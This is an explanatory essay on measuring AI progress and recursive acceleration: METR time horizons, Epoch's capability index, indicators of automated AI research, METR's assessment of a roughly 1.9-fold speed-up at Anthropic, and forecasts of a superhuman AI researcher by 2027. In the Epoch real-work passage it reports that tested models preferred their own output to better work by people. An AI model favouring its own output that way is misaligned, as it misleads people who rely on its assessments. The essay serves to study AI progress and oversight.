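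The doubling time is also fairly robust to errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty that METR had left out, such as people's failed attempts, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. Accounting for failed attempts changed the horizons themselves more, raising them by 28–47%. One possible bias remains untested. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, in which case the long tasks are harder than their times suggest and the true growth would be different.

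### The longest tasks and infinite horizons

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, you need tasks that it fails. METR's revised set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them and estimated the times for the rest. When a model passes most of the long tasks, the estimate of its 50% length depends on a handful of results.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026). The doubling time since o3 could therefore be anywhere from two to seven months. In May METR warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

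METR published a new version with much longer tasks on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes some capabilities as still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

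Longer tasks make it possible to measure longer horizons, but they don't answer Ord's objection that a horizon could become infinite on a narrow set of tasks without general intelligence becoming infinite. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of ruining its work in any given hour. It gets through 6.6 hours half the time, so its horizon is 6.6 hours. With a 1% chance, the horizon is 69 hours. With no fatal mistakes it is infinite, just as the average number of tasks per failure becomes infinite when accuracy reaches 100%. A good team of engineers may already have an infinite horizon in this sense, because it can keep finding and fixing its own errors however long the project is.

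This makes the trend hard to use for forecasting. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", looked for alternatives because nobody knows how long a horizon AI needs before it can take over all the coding at an AI company, or whether any finite horizon would be enough (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Forecasters who expect the horizon to grow super-exponentially therefore get very different dates from those who don't.

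### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The research group Epoch AI avoids human times altogether. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks, using a method that Ho and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method comes from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and chooses the values that best reproduce the scores in

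expected score = σ(α(C − D))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Suppose model A scores 27% on an easy test and a newer model, B, scores 73%. On a harder test where scores rise with capability at the same rate, B scores 27% and the newest model, C, scores 73%. The capability gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C, so C is twice as far above A as B is, even if A never took the harder test. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, notes that this allows a model to be scored when it has taken only some of the tests.

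The best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI estimates that growth accelerated by 90% in April 2024. It also finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. It links both to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to greater use of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from trial and error. The rise of reasoning models fits the October acceleration better than the April one, because OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model in September 2024.

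Like a chess rating, the index is scaled so that each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor. It has no natural zero, and steady progress appears as a straight line. A sudden doubling of the line's slope is good evidence that something changed, but not that a finite-time singularity is coming.

### What happens when a benchmark runs out

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. When Epoch AI launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Because the score is a percentage, it followed an S-curve, and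 would have whether mathematical ability was growing steadily or explosively. A later model can gain at most 2.4 points, however much better it is.

An index that combines benchmarks still needs some that the best models fail. In the formula, going from 98% to 99% on a test counts for as much as going from 50% to 67%. If the answer key is wrong on one question in a hundred, the difference between two excellent models can depend on that question. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 in November 2025, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. The range extends further above the score than below it, probably because few tests were hard enough to measure the model's full ability. New benchmarks solve this for a while, but the measured pace then depends on which ones Epoch AI adds.

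Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work, and the results differed considerably from those on FrontierMath. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on the index. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

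These results show that a score based on checkable tasks can miss a large difference in usefulness, but an average of 82% is too high to suggest that AI is far from being able to do such work. Epoch AI has run this test only once, so it gives a level of performance but no growth rate. The best evidence of acceleration therefore comes from tasks that a computer can mark, which are also the easiest to use in reinforcement learning.

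### Indicators of automated research

Even a perfect measure of AI capability would not show whether AI is helping to build better AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators of how far AI research and development has been automated and whether people can still oversee it. Some are experiments, such as comparing AI systems, people and mixed teams on the same research tasks. Others are staff surveys or figures that a company could take from its own records. The last column below gives examples of what else could produce the same sign.

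| Indicator | Sign of automation | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed for a given performance | Falls faster each year | More researchers or more experiments |
| Researchers' time | Moves from doing experiments to checking them | Stricter review rules |
| Number of researchers | Falls | Cost cutting |
| Computing power as a share of research spending | Rises | Larger training runs |
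| Division of computing power between activities | More goes to running models inside the company | More AI use outside research |
| Actions AI may take without approval | The list grows | Looser rules |

The share of research spending that goes to computing power is a small-scale version of Nordhaus's test based on capital's share of income. No indicator is convincing alone, and Chan and colleagues recommend reading them together. For example, if the number of researchers falls while efficiency improves faster, cost cutting is no longer a good explanation for the fall.

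*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported on their contributors' productivity and on the role of AI in their research. Neither company has said at what values of these metrics it would limit automation.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

The most detailed estimate of the feedback loop concerns Anthropic. METR staff worked at the company from August to October 2026, conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from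 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

The earlier period begins almost exactly when Epoch AI's index first sped up. If both estimates are right and the two versions of the index are comparable, Anthropic's models are now improving about 3.6 times as fast as the best models did before 2024. Two jumps in about 18 months resemble continuing acceleration more than a single jump does, although the second jump would be much smaller if the figure of 1.4 is right.

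METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers.

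Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained pace reached before AI contributed much, plausibly because of automated research. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic said at about the same time that it "may imminently meet" it. The interval around the estimate of 1.9 is too wide to settle which of them is right. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

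Cotra also works out how much faster researchers must be working if progress in capability has doubled. Capability depends on algorithms and on the computing power used in training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, and computing power still does. Algorithms must then contribute three units to double the total from two to four, so they must improve three times as fast as before. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as computing power, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

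Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, but such reports can be badly wrong. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still misjudge how much time they save.

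### Forecasts based on the speed-up

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought the AI Futures Project's forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

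Their main evidence is that AI has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, which is what you get by attributing 80% of METR's 1.9-fold speed-up to AI. They extend several trends from there:

- Research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027.
- Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated give late 2027.
- Staff reports of how much faster they work give mid-2028.

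The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the data comes from one company. The group's full model gives February 2027 when restricted to simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. But even the version with the most aggressive assumptions had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%. An outcome that unlikely suggests the model may be wrong, in which case the matching futures aren't a reliable guide. Lifland and colleagues investigated why it had failed but reached no firm conclusion. If METR's estimate is right, their update does show that progress was much faster than they had expected three months earlier.

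### Algorithms, experiments and the returns to research

A company can also speed up progress by buying more chips, without any feedback from AI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave some evidence against this explanation for faster progress on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and he said public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

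Kaplan's account slightly lowers Cotra's figures. If algorithms used to contribute four times as much as training compute, they need to improve only 2.25 times as fast for overall progress to double. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms became about six times as efficient each year, so a model could match last year's performance with a sixth of the computing power. Improving 2.25 times as fast would still mean a remarkable 56-fold gain in one year. Anthropic could test this by publishing the first indicator in the table above.

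Whether such gains reinforce themselves depends on the returns to research. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, automated research on AI efficiency leads to hyperbolic growth if λ is larger than β, which means that the contribution of extra AI researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The ratio λ/β is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, and the threshold is 1. In an earlier paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden put the ratio at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The central estimate is only just above the threshold, and the range leaves open whether an explosion would occur. For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a ratio of about 5, but chips may be a poor guide to algorithms.

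The main objection is that experiments limit the speed of research. Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If labour and experiments matter equally and the supply of chips is fixed, better algorithms increase the number of AI researchers but not the number of experiments. Only half of λ then contributes to the feedback, so an explosion requires λ/β to be above 2, well over the central estimate of 1.2.

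People who expect an explosion anyway reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a test needs half as much, the same chips can run twice as many tests, and the threshold goes back to 1. Better researchers also waste fewer experiments. Chan and colleagues cite an early study in which AI sometimes beat human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks. The reply is weaker for ideas that work only at full scale, because a company has to test them on its largest models, which may keep getting larger.

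Labour and experiments may also be harder to substitute for each other than Cotra assumes. The table shows how much research speeds up when labour increases but computing power for experiments stays fixed. The middle column uses her square-root rule. The right-hand column uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which means a shortage of either input limits how much the other can contribute.

| Research labour | Pace of research, square-root rule | Pace of research, elasticity of 0.5 |
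|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 times |

In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from data on four AI companies. In one version of their model, labour and computing power were good substitutes. In the other, which allowed for experiments getting larger as AI models do, they were complements, as in the right-hand column. Whitfill and Wu could not tell from the data which version was right.

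*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in the newer Anthropic assessment, METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. But if the staff really do work twelve times as fast, the square-root rule predicts that algorithms should improve about 3.5 times as fast, and an elasticity of 0.5 predicts about 1.8 times. Cotra's estimate of two to three times lies between them. The two predictions would diverge further as AI took over more of the work. Under the square-root rule, another fourfold rise in research labour would double the pace of research again, whereas with an elasticity of 0.5 it would make almost no difference unless Anthropic also bought more chips.
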